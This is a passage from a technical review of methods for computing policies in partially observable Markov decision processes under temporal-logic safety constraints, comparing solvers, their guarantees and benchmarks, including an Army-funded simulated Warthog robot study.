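In the supplement to the 2021 paper, Djeumou and colleagues make the stronger claim that on large problems SARSOP is at least two orders of magnitude slower whenever it succeeds. The table supports this only for the smaller versions of Evade, where SARSOP ran for the full hour and SCPForward took 26 seconds. Even this ratio of 137 may exaggerate the difference. SARSOP normally stops when its upper and lower bounds on the best reward nearly meet, whereas SCPForward stops without proving that its policy is close to the best. SARSOP may therefore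 have found its policy long before the hour was over.

Two other solvers did worse. SolvePOMDP ran out of time on every problem except Maze, and on Obstacle it had reached a reward of only 5.05 after an hour. PRISM-POMDP either ran out of memory or could not accept the negative rewards.

The large Evade model is the largest problem, with 36,361 states, but it also has 18,383 readings, so a reading leaves about two possible states on average, compared with 20 in the smaller Obstacle model. Memoryless policies come within about 1% of SARSOP's reward in every problem that SARSOP solved except the Maze, where they earn 18% less. The experiments show that SCPForward can handle large linear programs, but the large problems provide little evidence about tasks in which the agent must remember a lot.

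### Verified controllers in 2026

These solver times date from 2021 and 2022. A newer measure of scale comes from Chakraborty and colleagues, who in May 2026 published *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*. Their program, CPLUS, searches for a finite-state controller that avoids bad states with a probability above a given threshold. It has no demonstrations and no separate task reward. It works in a loop:

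1. A planner called DESPOT simulates possible futures and recommends an action for a given history of readings and actions.
2. An automata-learning algorithm generalizes these recommendations into a finite-state controller.
3. The model checker Storm computes the controller's exact probability of staying safe. If this is above the threshold, CPLUS returns the controller.
4. Otherwise, Storm lists paths to bad states whose total probability is too high. CPLUS looks for a point on these paths where the controller and the planner choose different actions, corrects the controller and returns to step 2.

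DESPOT offers no guarantee, but Storm checks the result, so every controller that CPLUS returns meets the threshold in the model. CPLUS may fail to find such a controller even if one exists.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with PAYNT, which searches through controllers of increasing size, and with Storm's own exploration of beliefs. All had a limit of 600 seconds. CPLUS can also handle goals, by requiring the agent to reach them within a fixed number of steps. A selection of the results:

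| Problem | States | Readings | Threshold | CPLUS time (s) | PAYNT time (s) | Storm's probability and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 15 | 8 | 0.8 | 7.95 | 0.01 | 0.99 in 232 s |
| Hallway, 50 steps | 154 | 4 | 0.99 | 138.77 | none | 1.00 in 1 s |
| Rocks | 332 | 66 | 0.5 | 32.61 | 0.05 | 1.00 in 7 s |
| Missing card, 5 cards | 306 | 14 | 0.5 | 44.74 | none | 0.85 in 8 s |
| Duplicate card, 5 cards | 356 | 14 | 0.5 | none | none | 0.51 in 93 s |

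In the hallway problem, the robot has to go right 50 times and then down. The policy is simple, but the controller needs many memory states to count the steps. CPLUS found a controller with 53 states, while PAYNT found none in time. When Storm replaced DESPOT as the planner, CPLUS took only 23 seconds. In the card problems, the agent draws cards at random and has to guess which card is missing from the deck or appears twice. Finding a duplicate takes more memory because the agent has to count how often it has drawn each card.

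PAYNT is much faster when a small controller is enough. For the cheese maze, it found a memoryless controller in 0.01 seconds, while Storm explored 17 million beliefs. Storm did worst on random grids where the robot must avoid holes forever and cannot tell safe cells apart. It found no policy with a positive probability of safety on any of them, because it stops exploring at some point and does not guarantee safety afterwards. On the largest of these grids, with 400 cells and a threshold of 0.5, PAYNT solved four of five cases and CPLUS solved none. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that no single method is best and recommend running several.

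None of these models has more than about 400 states, so the large Evade model is roughly 90 times larger. But the tasks differ, because SCPForward's figures are for rewards without a rule, while CPLUS has to meet a probability threshold and prove that it does. CPLUS would also run slowly with Evade's 18,383 readings, because its learning algorithm takes longer as the number of readings grows. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test SCPForward, so its performance on their problems is unknown.

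Methods for some simpler requirements can handle larger models. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024), which presents a method for maximizing the probability of reaching a goal, includes a 6,834-state model in its benchmarks. For rules that must hold with probability 1, Junges, Jansen and Seshia had already found a policy for a 13,021-state version of Avoid in 40 seconds on one laptop core. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split a model into parts and compute a shield for each. They report that this keeps agents safe in environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods can handle. The last two methods require only the set of possible transitions, not their probabilities, so neither can enforce a probability threshold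 such as 0.9.

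## The simulated robot and the sponsor's report

In the benchmark problems, the agent moves on a grid and the experts have no reason to break the rule. Djeumou and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in which the demonstrations broke it. They used Unity, a video game engine, to simulate a Clearpath Warthog, a four-wheeled ground robot, in a three-dimensional village.

### An abstract model of a village

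The simulated robot drives continuously, but a linear program needs a finite list of states. The abstract model of the village has 3,350 states, 33,254 transitions and 944 observations. That is less than a tenth of the states in the largest benchmark problem, so the test adds realism and not scale. The robot's software has three main parts, and each corresponds to a part of the model:

| Software | What it does in the simulator | Counterpart in the abstract model |
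|---|---|---|
| Mapping | assembles a map and locates the robot on it | states: positions on a grid |
| Perception | labels the terrain by type | observations: terrain up to four cells away, classified correctly with probability 0.9 |
| Planning | finds a path to the next position and follows it | actions: moves between cells |

Djeumou and colleagues built this model from a ground-truth map of the village, so the algorithm had the correct terrain for every state when it computed the policy. Limited visual range and wrong labels affected only the robot while it was driving.

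### Gravel on the way to the goal

A person drove the robot by remote control for ten demonstrations, which often crossed gravel. The rule $\neg\text{gravel}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{goal}$ ("no gravel until the goal") had to hold with probability at least 0.9. The learner that had the rule avoided gravel, while the learner without it did not. The test runs started from different places than the demonstrations, so neither learner could retrace a route it had seen.

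The demonstrations point towards gravel, so the rule must be what makes the first learner avoid it. But a fixed penalty for gravel might have worked as well.

The result is also a little surprising, because if gravel is one of the reward features, matching the expert means crossing it about as often as the expert did. In the two-route example, this led the robot to copy the expert's risky choices despite the penalty. The Warthog may have avoided this because the loop stopped early, or because following the rule and matching the expert conflicted less than they seem to.

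Djeumou and colleagues also report a difference of 294% between the two learners, but their wording makes it hard to tell what they are comparing. The number supports little more than a large gap in favor of the learner with the rule. If it compares total rewards, it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. For example, totals of 10 and 39.4 differ by 294%, but adding 100 to both reduces the difference to 27% without changing either policy. A ratio between two learners also can't establish that either met the threshold of 0.9.

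### "Until" and "weak until"

The paper remarks that this rule does not require the robot to reach the goal. But the standard "until" does require it, so a robot that parks on the road forever breaks the rule. The remark fits a different operator, "weak until", usually written $\mathbf{W}$:

$$a\ \mathbf{W}\ b \;=\; (a\ \mathbf{U}\ b)\ \vee\ \mathbf{G}\,a .$$

The symbol $\vee$ means "or", so the second condition never has to become true if the first holds forever. The parked robot satisfies this version.

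Suppose a policy reaches the goal without touching gravel in 85% of runs, drives onto gravel first in 5%, and wanders on the road forever in the remaining 10%. Its satisfaction probability is 0.85 under "until", which misses the threshold, and 0.95 under "weak until", which meets it. Djeumou and colleagues compute satisfaction as the probability of reaching the target set. With the goal as the target, the wandering runs don't count toward that probability, so their program enforces the standard "until" regardless of the remark. To enforce the weak version, the program would have to cap the probability of driving onto gravel before the goal at 0.1, like the cap on bad cells in the Maze.

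The two versions also give the learner different information. Under the standard "until", the rule includes both the destination and the prohibition, while a learner without the rule has to infer them from the demonstrations.

### The Army's first-year report

The U.S. Army's *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (2020) announced the project behind this work, a three-year agreement between the Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin. The project aimed to build a robot that soldiers could teach in the field. For example, a soldier would steer a loaded robot across a river in friendly territory repeatedly until the system could give assurance that it had learned to cross safely.

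Lennon (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with High-Level Task Information (Year 1)*, reported to the laboratory on the first year of work. Lennon also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the method, so this sponsor's report is not an independent account. It is useful mainly because it describes what did not work.

The laboratory had already taught a physical robot terrain preferences from demonstrations, without any rules. Lennon notes that such demonstrations do not show whether terrain is dangerous or merely less preferred. A rule can make that distinction and can also add context, such as requiring one behavior in a secured area and another within range of enemy artillery.

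The team began with an older method that assumes the state is visible. Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017), in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, combine the model with the rule's automaton and then choose reward weights by gradient descent. The objective is the likelihood of the demonstrations under the resulting policy plus a weight $\mu$ (not a visitation count here) times the sum of the satisfaction probabilities from all starting states. The 2017 paper uses maximum likelihood and adds a bonus for satisfaction, although Lennon describes the method as maximum-entropy learning with a penalty for violations.

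Wen and colleagues tested it on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The agent had to visit two green cells in either order and then a yellow one, and never enter a red cell. No demonstration covered the upper right corner. They compared three learners:

- The first had only the demonstrations. It learned negative weights for visiting green cells and for avoiding red ones, both the opposite of what the task requires.
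- The second also had the automaton, so it could keep track of which green cells it had visited. It did much better, but it was still weakest in the corner that the demonstrations missed.
- The third also had the satisfaction bonus, with $\mu = 0.01$. Its satisfaction probability was at least 0.962 from every starting state and 0.999 on average.

Djeumou and colleagues don't report numbers like those last two. But Wen and colleagues' method didn't require the 0.962, since it has no threshold $\lambda$. A designer has to try values of $\mu$ and look at the result. When Wen and colleagues varied $\mu$, the average satisfaction probability changed a lot, while the likelihood of the demonstrations hardly changed.

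They also removed "avoid red cells" from the rule the learner received but kept the demonstrations. Overall performance fell only slightly, so the agent had picked up most of the prohibition from the expert. However, its performance next to the red cells could be much worse.

### Camp Lejeune

Lennon estimates that the Army's simulated version of Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base, might need a grid of 250 by 250 cells. That is 625 times as many cells as in the 2017 test and about 19 times the number of states in the village model. The simulation has no ready-made grid. The robot builds its map and labels the terrain while it drives, so the team first had it explore a region and then extracted a grid from the map.

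On this grid, the robot learned from demonstrations to prefer road to grass while avoiding areas that were off limits under the rule. But its behavior was unreliable. Lennon gives no failure rate and does not settle the cause, which may be uncertainty about the terrain, because the labels can change as the robot moves, or a failure of the learned behavior to transfer from one region or environment to another.

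The 2017 method's policies do not transfer to other maps, because each one assigns directions to the cells of a particular map. A policy based on sensor readings is more portable in principle, since "gravel ahead" means the same in any village, but its satisfaction probability must be recomputed for each village.

In a third line of work, Memarian, Xu and colleagues tried to avoid hand-picking reward features. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they trained a neural network to find the features while also learning the automaton for the task. According to Lennon, this outperformed other inverse reinforcement learning methods on a 14-by-14 grid, but it took between 2,000 and 10,000 iterations. The team judged this too many for the Army's simulator and stopped the research. Lennon adds that that much training might be worthwhile if it carried over to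 other environments, which was uncertain.

The plan for the second year was to put the POMDP method into the Army's software, see whether it made the robot more reliable in Camp Lejeune, and then study transfer between regions and between environments. No second-year report appears to be public. The village test covers part of this plan by running the POMDP method on a simulated robot with realistic software. But it compares learners with and without the rule, so it does not show whether the POMDP method is more reliable than the 2017 method. The new starting positions test transfer within one village, whose map the algorithm already had.

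### From the model to a machine

The requirement of 0.9 in the village applies to the abstract model. A policy that meets it there may do worse in Unity, and worse still on a physical robot. One reason is that a different starting distribution alone can change the satisfaction probability.

The model treats errors in the readings as independent from step to step. If each label is wrong 10% of the time and the robot takes the majority of five independent looks at the same patch, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. A real camera that mistakes pale dirt for gravel will probably make the same mistake on every look, in which case five looks are no better than one. A policy with memory could exploit this optimistic assumption.

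Small errors in the transition probabilities also add up. If the true risk is 0.4% per move instead of the modeled 0.2%, the probability of staying off gravel on a route of 50 moves falls from 0.905 to 0.82. A robot driving between two road cells may also cut across the corner of a gravel cell, which the model does not represent if it treats the move as a single jump.

Test runs in the simulator could measure the combined effect. If 29 independent runs all satisfied the rule, they would support a satisfaction probability above 0.9 with 95% confidence. Djeumou and colleagues do not report such an estimate.

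The Army expected testing to move to a physical Warthog by mid-2022. There appears to be no published test of this method on a physical robot. The closest experiment used a different method but was funded under the same agreement and involved some of the same researchers. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) split a navigation task into short subtasks and trained a separate policy for each by trial and error. The robot had to reach its goal with probability at least 0.95. They estimated each policy's success rate from 100 runs in a fast simulator that assumes perfect knowledge of the robot's position. They then tested the policies in a slower simulator that runs the robot's actual software, and finally on the physical robot.

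On the first route, the paths from four runs on the physical Warthog and five in the slower simulator were almost indistinguishable. The researchers then blocked the route with a barricade. The system chose a way around the other side of a building and trained policies for the new subtasks. These policies succeeded in five consecutive runs in the slower simulator, which shows with 95% confidence only that their success probability is at least about 0.55. On the physical robot, one of the policies never turned the robot to the required heading. Neary and colleagues think the simulated dynamics were probably wrong, particularly for turning on loose gravel.

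They repaired it by redefining the subtask to require gentler turns and retraining that policy and its two neighbors. After that, the robot completed the route consistently. Because the task was divided into subtasks, the other policies could stay as they were. SCPForward computes one policy for the whole model, so a similar discovery about gravel would require correcting the transition probabilities and solving the whole problem again, though the old policy could serve as the starting point.

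## Guarantees offered by other methods

SCPForward computes the satisfaction probability of its final policy exactly, for the given model and target set, but this probability may be below $\lambda$. Some methods for related problems offer stronger guarantees, but with restrictions, such as not supporting infinite runs or a separate reward, or handling only some kinds of hidden information. Only one of the methods below uses demonstrations, and it infers the specification instead of enforcing a given one, so most of the comparison concerns the forward problem.

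### Randomizing among whole policies

The closest counterpart is *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023). It also maximizes a reward in a known POMDP while satisfying a temporal-logic rule with probability at least $\lambda$, but it uses LTL$_f$, a variant of LTL for finite runs. A run ends at a random time or when the agent reaches a goal, and its expected length must be finite. A run satisfies the rule if the automaton reading it ends in an accepting state. The satisfaction probability is therefore the expected value of a reward of 1 given when a run ends in an accepting state, so the method doesn't need to search for end components.

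Finite runs also let the reward and the rule share one model with a single set of counts. If each step ends the run with probability $1-\gamma$, the agent is still running at step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected undiscounted reward over these runs equals the expected discounted reward over infinite ones. However, a rule like "always avoid the bad cells" becomes weaker, because it applies only until the run ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, runs last 99 moves on average, and a robot with a 0.1% risk per move satisfies the rule with probability 0.91. On an infinite run, the same robot would break the rule with probability 1.

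Kalagarla and colleagues avoid the nonconvexity of a single controller by using mixed policies. Before the run starts, the agent draws one deterministic policy at random and follows it to the end. The robot at the two identical doors did this when it flipped a coin once and remembered the result. Both the reward and the satisfaction probability are linear in the mixing weights, and any mixture of two mixtures is another mixture, so the problem is a linear program with one unknown for every deterministic policy.

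There are far too many policies to list, so the algorithm finds useful ones one at a time. It keeps a multiplier $m$ between 0 and a chosen cap $B$ and repeats three steps:

1. SARSOP finds a policy that maximizes the reward plus $m$ times the satisfaction probability.
2. Simulated runs estimate that policy's satisfaction probability.
3. The multiplier rises if the estimate is below $\lambda$ and falls if it is above.

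After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns the mixture that gives each of the $K$ policies probability $1/K$. Let $R^*$ be the best reward that any mixture can earn under the rule, and $R_{\max}$ the best reward without it. If the solver and the estimates are exact and the multiplier changes by suitably small steps, the returned mixture satisfies

$$R \ge R^* - B\,e_K, \qquad \Pr(\varphi) \ge \lambda - \frac{R_{\max}-R^*}{B} - e_K, \qquad e_K = 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 3}{K}} .$$

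A second theorem adds the errors of the solver and the estimates to these bounds.

The term $(R_{\max}-R^*)/B$ remains however long the algorithm runs. When the multiplier is at its cap $B$, a shortfall of $s$ is penalized by $Bs$, and violating the specification gains at most $R_{\max}-R^*$ in reward, so the penalty exceeds the gain for any shortfall larger than $(R_{\max}-R^*)/B$. The same argument applies to SCPForward with $\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}$ in place of $B$, but only if SCPForward has found the best policy for its penalized objective, which it cannot guarantee. SARSOP does return a bound on how far its policy is from the best one.

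The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. With $K=100$, $e_K$ is about 0.30, so the highest satisfaction probability it can guarantee for a threshold of 0.9 is 0.6. Reducing $e_K$ to 0.01 would take about 88,000 rounds, each of which requires solving a POMDP. The published runs with $K=100$ used a step size of 2, while the theorem prescribes about 0.015 for $B=5$ and less for larger caps, so the good results in those runs do not follow from the theorem.

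The main case studies were all on grids:

| Task | What is hidden | $\lambda$ | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach one cell, always avoid others | exact position | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| reach $a$ or $b$; after $b$, visit $c$ before $d$ | exact position | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| reach a cell and avoid an object | which of two corners holds the object | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| visit two cells in the required order | the order, until the agent visits a third cell | 0.90 | 0.87 |
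| two agents: avoid collisions, visit cells in order | the order, from one of the agents | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Three of the five policies fall short, by 0.01 to 0.04. Nine further runs on the second task used thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each with caps of $B=5$, 50 and 500. The runs with $B=5$ missed each threshold by 0.01. The runs with the two larger caps met every threshold and lowered the reward by at most about 3%.

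The third task shows a drawback of mixed policies. The agent usually passes near the corner where its sensor is reliable, finds out whether the object is there, and then goes to the better of the safe corners. But in rare runs it draws one of the few policies in the mixture that ignore the rule and just collect the reward. The threshold applies to the mixture as a whole, so a designer who draws one policy for each robot, instead of a new one for each run, could end up with a robot that never follows the rule.

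The method also cannot run faster than its POMDP solver. In the comparison by Djeumou and colleagues, SARSOP found no policy within an hour for the large versions of Avoid and Evade, so the method's first round would not have finished on those models in that time.

### Target regions when the state is hidden

A rule such as "keep returning to the charger" applies to infinite runs, so there is no last step at which to check an automaton. Zhou and colleagues work with such rules and warn against computing target regions as if the state were visible. Each state in such a region has some policy that satisfies the rule with probability 1, but if several states look alike, there may be no single policy that works for all of them. They call this the common policy issue.

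Their example has two regions. In the first, states $s_0$ and $s_3$ look alike but need different actions. In the second, which contains $s_2$ and $s_5$, repeating action $a$ succeeds from both states, so the agent does not need to know which one it is in. The agent starts in $s_1$, where $c$ is the only optimal action. But a planner that gives all four states in these regions a reward of 1 rates $a$ and $c$ as equally good.

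Djeumou and colleagues compute their target set $\mathcal{T}$ with standard graph algorithms, so their method has the same problem for some rules. Suppose a robot must keep charging forever and starts at one of two docks, each with probability 0.5. At the first dock, the left socket charges the robot and the right one destroys it. At the second dock, the sockets are reversed. The robot cannot sense which dock it is at. A robot that could would succeed with probability 1, so the graph search marks both docks as targets. Every run then starts inside $\mathcal{T}$, and the sum of $\mu^{\mathrm{sp}}$ over $\mathcal{T}$ is 1 for every policy.

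The robot's best policy is to choose one socket and stay with it, which succeeds with probability 0.5. If it randomizes between the sockets, it eventually uses the wrong one with probability 1. SCPForward's policies always randomize, because the trust region keeps every action's probability above zero. SCPForward would therefore report a satisfaction probability of 1 for a policy whose true probability is 0.

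A different verification step would catch this. Once the policy is fixed, the model and the controller form an ordinary Markov chain, and a model checker can compute the exact probability that the chain satisfies an LTL rule. At the docks, that probability would be 0. This step would correct the reported number but not the search, because the linear programs would still target the wrong states.

The published experiments of Djeumou and colleagues do not include a rule of this type. Five of their six benchmark rules, and the rule for the village, use "eventually" or "until". For these rules, the probability of reaching $\mathcal{T}$ is correct if $\mathcal{T}$ contains only states in which the rule has already been satisfied, but wrong if it also contains states from which a robot with full sight could still satisfy the rule. The results in Avoid suggest that $\mathcal{T}$ contained no such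 states. The rule there turned a learner that stood still into one that reached the exit, and it would have had no effect if the starting states had counted as targets. The sixth rule, for the Maze, avoids the problem if the program counts arrivals in bad cells.

### A certified lower bound

Zhou and colleagues replace the optimistic regions with ones that an agent can use. Their method tracks the belief support, the set of states that have positive probability in the agent's belief. Whether an agent can satisfy a rule with probability 1 depends only on this set. The method searches for winning supports. A support is winning if one policy, based on the support alone, satisfies the rule with probability 1 from every state in the set.

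Most beliefs also include states outside any winning support. For these beliefs, the method uses the probability of the most likely winning support within the belief. Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 to four states. Repeating $a$ wins from the first two, repeating $c$ wins from the last, and nothing wins from the third. The agent can commit to $a$ and succeed with probability at least 0.5. It cannot add the last state's 0.4 to reach 0.9, because it would have to take two different actions at once. Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected probability of the most likely winning support, when the agent commits, is a lower bound on the best achievable satisfaction probability.

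In the two-dock example, the bound is 0.5, which is the best the robot can do. The bound can also be far too low. For the machine that needs longer and longer waits before each run, policies can satisfy the specification with probability arbitrarily close to 1. But there is no winning support, since every start carries some risk, and the bound is therefore 0.

A simulation-based tree search then looks for good actions by comparing, at every belief, further exploration with committing to the policy of a winning support. In a small test with about ten states, the agent must keep visiting $s_3$ or $s_8$ while avoiding $s_2$ and $s_7$. The search found a path to a belief of 0.8 on $s_8$ and 0.2 on $s_7$, and then committed to the policy for $s_8$. An earlier method by Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), which rewards state-based regions, gave a probability of 1 of satisfying the rule on this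 problem, but its policy never satisfied it. No deterministic memoryless controller succeeds from the starting state either.

A selection of the larger tests shows both the reach and the limits of the approach. The states include those of the automaton, and the times cover both the construction of the reward and the search:

| Problem | Rule | States | Probability found | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
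| Hallway | reach a place and stay there | 180 | 0.707 | 53 |
| Rocks, 4 × 4 | good rock, then exit; no bad rock | 1,024 | 0.453 | 121 |
| Rocks, 7 × 7 | the same | 3,136 | 0.180 | 235 |
| Grid, 50 × 50 | reach the goal; avoid traps | 7,500 | 0.334 | 93 |
| Grid, 50 × 50 | reach the goal again and again; avoid traps | 5,000 | 0.530 | 70 |
| Grid, 120 × 120 | reach the goal; avoid traps | 43,200 | 0.000 | 374 |
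| Grid, 120 × 120 | reach the goal again and again; avoid traps | 28,800 | 0.058 | 250 |

The method finishes on models with more than 40,000 states, but on the largest grid it finds almost nothing for these two rules. (A third rule on that grid, "avoid traps, and after the second goal eventually reach the first", gets a probability of 1.)

On the 50 × 50 grid, the search found a probability of 0.334 for the easier rule, reaching the goal once, and 0.530 for the harder rule, reaching it again and again. Any run that satisfies the harder rule also satisfies the easier one, so the best probability for the easier rule is at least 0.530, and the search fell short of it by at least 0.196. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the easier rule's larger automaton, which makes the product larger and the search deeper. The method gives no upper bound, so a low result may mean that the task is hard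 or that the search was too shallow.

It also has no separate reward. The agent maximizes only the satisfaction probability, so a designer cannot ask for the fastest policy that succeeds 90% of the time.

### Learning from recent observations

All the guarantees so far require known transition and observation probabilities. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. The agent learns by acting, and its policy depends only on the last $l+1$ readings and the last $l$ actions. The algorithm treats each possible window of readings and actions as a visible state, which turns the POMDP into an ordinary constrained MDP. The constraint limits an expected discounted cost, not a satisfaction probability.

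Forgetting everything before the window is harmless only if old information stops mattering, an assumption called filter stability. Suppose two agents in the same POMDP have different beliefs because their histories differ, and both then take the same action and get the same reading. Filter stability requires the distance between their beliefs to fall to at most $1-\kappa$ times its previous value, for some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The distance is half the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between the probabilities the two beliefs assign to that state. After $l$ shared steps, at most $(1-\kappa)^l$ of the original distance is left.

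Under this assumption, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the discounted reward and the discounted cost of a policy in the window model differ from their true values by at most

$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The designer can make up for this error by tightening the limit. If the true limit on the cost is $d$ and the algorithm uses $d-\delta(l)$ in the window model, every policy that meets the tighter limit there also meets the true one. For near-optimal policies to meet the tighter limit, the POMDP must have some policy whose cost is more than $2\delta(l)$ below $d$.

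The learning algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a multiplier on the cost. Zaccaria and colleagues bound the average loss of reward and the average violation over the $K$ policies that the algorithm produces. The bounds combine $\delta(l)$, the error in estimating values from samples, and a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. The tightened limit removes $\delta(l)$ from the bound on the violation. A bound on the average guarantees nothing about the last policy or about safety during learning. An agent can achieve the average by drawing one of the $K$ policies at random before each run, which is again a mixed policy.

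The assumption fails in the Maze. Suppose one robot knows it is in s7 and another knows it is in s6. Both move down and see side walls. The first is now in s10 or s7 and the second is in s9 or s6, so their beliefs are as far apart as before. The same happens with any hidden fact that never changes, such as whether a rock is dangerous. It would also happen with many LTL rules. To apply the method to "visit $a$ and then $b$", a designer would add the automaton state to the model. If the agent cannot observe that state, a history that includes a visit to $a$ and one that does not can remain distinct forever.

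Even where the assumption holds, a useful bound may require impractically long windows. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, $\delta(4)$ is 12.5, which exceeds the largest possible total cost of 10. Reducing $\delta(l)$ to 0.1 takes $l = 11$. With five readings and four actions, there are about $10^{15}$ possible windows of that length.

The experiments used a 7 by 7 grid with this many readings and actions, and windows up to $l=4$, which allows about 840,000 possibilities. The robot had to reach a goal while keeping its discounted number of visits to unsafe cells below 0.692. After 10,000 rounds, the policies without history had an average reward of 1.60 and exceeded the limit by 0.68. With $l=4$, the average reward was 3.33 and the policies exceeded the limit by 0.24, or about a third. A reference policy that used the known model and the full history had a reward of 3.43 and stayed within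 the limit.

Zaccaria and colleagues did not tighten the limit in these runs because they did not know $\kappa$. When they tried three tighter limits for $l=3$, the cost and the reward both fell. The main runs also computed each policy's value exactly in the window model, so they did not test learning from samples. Performance was generally worse in separate runs that estimated the values from simulated trajectories.

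### Transition probabilities known only within a range

Some methods assume that a model's probabilities are known only to within a range, such as a slip probability between 0.03 and 0.5. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) looks for a memoryless policy that meets a threshold for every choice of probabilities within given intervals. The threshold can be a minimum probability of reaching a target or a maximum expected cost, and several can apply at once. A satisfaction probability of 0.9 computed for a single slip probability may not hold on a more slippery floor, and this method addresses that problem by covering the whole interval.

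For each state and action, the infinitely many valid choices of probabilities form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, so the constraints only need to be imposed at its corners. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of successor states, but most models have only a few successors per action. The intervals for different states are independent, so the policy must satisfy the constraints even if the floor is slippery in the worst places and dry elsewhere. This is more cautious than necessary if the true slip rate is unknown but the same everywhere.

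The problem still multiplies two unknowns, here the probability of an action and the probability of success from the next state. Suilen and colleagues handle the product with a convex-concave procedure. They write

$$2yz = (y+z)^2 - (y^2+z^2),$$

keep the first part, which is convex, and replace the second with its tangent at the current solution. The tangent always errs on the same side. With current values of 0.5 and 0.5 and new values of 0.6 and 0.7, the true product is 0.42 and the procedure's upper estimate is 0.445. SCPForward's linearization gives 0.40 for the same numbers, and its error can go in either direction. Because the error here is always on the cautious side, a solution that needs no slack satisfies the original constraints. The cost is that each subproblem has quadratic constraints, so it is no longer a linear program.

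After each iteration, a separate check computes the worst-case probability or cost of the current policy, and the procedure stops when the policy passes. Every policy it returns therefore meets the threshold. CPLUS, the program of Chakraborty and colleagues, also guarantees this, but SCPForward does not. If the procedure fails to find such a policy, which can happen even when one exists, it restarts from another policy.

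The largest test is a model for avoiding collisions between aircraft, with 175,861 states and 1,905 readings. The probability that the sensor is correct is given as exactly 0.95, as an interval from 0.90 to 0.95, or as an interval from 0.75 to 0.95. For a threshold of 0.93, finding a policy took 137 seconds with the exact probability, 637 with the narrower interval and 1,314 with the wider one. At 0.95 the procedure found no policy for the wider interval, and at 0.97 it succeeded only with the exact probability. In a small maze, wide intervals raised the number of iterations for the strictest cost limit from 49 to 2,122.

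Suilen and colleagues write that general temporal-logic rules can be reduced to reaching a target, citing Bouton and colleagues' method. Zhou and colleagues found this reduction too optimistic for rules about infinite runs. The examples here involve only reaching a goal, avoiding danger or limiting a cost, so the common policy issue does not affect them.

### Rules about the agent's belief

*Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2021) avoids hidden target regions in another way, by writing rules about the belief itself in a temporal-logic variant called iLTL. One such rule is "from some point on, the probability of being at the goal always stays above 0.8". The agent has access to its own belief, so it can always check whether such a condition holds. But the rule limits the risk at each moment,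 not over the whole run. Even if the probability of being in a bad cell is always below 0.1, the probability that the robot enters one at some point can be much higher.

For every combination of a belief and an automaton state, the method learns the best future reward and the highest probability of satisfying the rule. Apart from occasional exploration, the agent then chooses only among actions for which that probability is 1. This does not guarantee that the agent will satisfy a rule like "eventually reach the goal". If waiting never makes the goal unreachable, the probability for waiting is always 1, and an agent that earns more by waiting can put off the goal forever.

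Wang and colleagues state that the algorithm converges, but the proof relies on both values being convex functions of the belief. For the rule "the probability of $s_1$ is now between 0.4 and 0.6", the second value is 1 inside this range and 0 outside it, so it is not convex. Their algorithm also updates beliefs with the transition and observation probabilities, although they describe these as unknown. They report no experiments.

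### Inferring the rule from demonstrations

In the methods above, a designer supplies the rule. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) infers the rule, as a temporal-logic formula, from demonstrations and a known task reward. A genetic algorithm combines and alters formulas to find one that every demonstration satisfies and earlier learned policies often violate. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize reward under this formula, and the two steps alternate. The agent sees the full state. Training only discourages violations, so the method does not guarantee a probability of satisfying the formula.

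The method recovered a rule from 20 demonstrations that was close to the true one, "always avoid red, and avoid blue until you reach green", with nearly the right distances. Cho and colleagues then trained policies on the recovered rule and kept only the runs that satisfied it. Of these runs, 1.3% broke the true rule. In the same test for "visit red, green and blue in this order", 18.5% did. In new environments, the method broke the true rules less often than all five alternatives, but it still broke them in 63.3% of runs when inserting a peg into a tilted hole. Most of these violations were slight. A physical robot arm inserted the peg at three new angles, after four hours of further training for each.

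This approach could not have produced the rule for the simulated village. The demonstrations there often crossed gravel, so the genetic algorithm would have rejected the formula "no gravel until the goal." The algorithm can only find rules the expert already follows, whereas Djeumou and colleagues use the rule to correct the expert.

### The methods side by side

"Reward" in the second column means that the method also optimizes a reward separate from the rule.

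| Method | Kind of rule | Model | Policy | Guarantee | Largest problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djeumou and colleagues | LTL with threshold; reward or demonstrations | known | randomized controller of fixed size | exact satisfaction probability if the target set is right; may be below $\lambda$ | 3,350 states (village); 36,361 without a rule |
| Kalagarla and colleagues | LTL on finite runs with threshold; reward | known | random draw among whole policies | bounds on lost reward and on the shortfall | two agents on a 5 × 15 grid |
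| Zhou and colleagues | full LTL, no threshold | known | deterministic, based on the belief | lower bound on the satisfaction probability | 43,200 states with the automaton |
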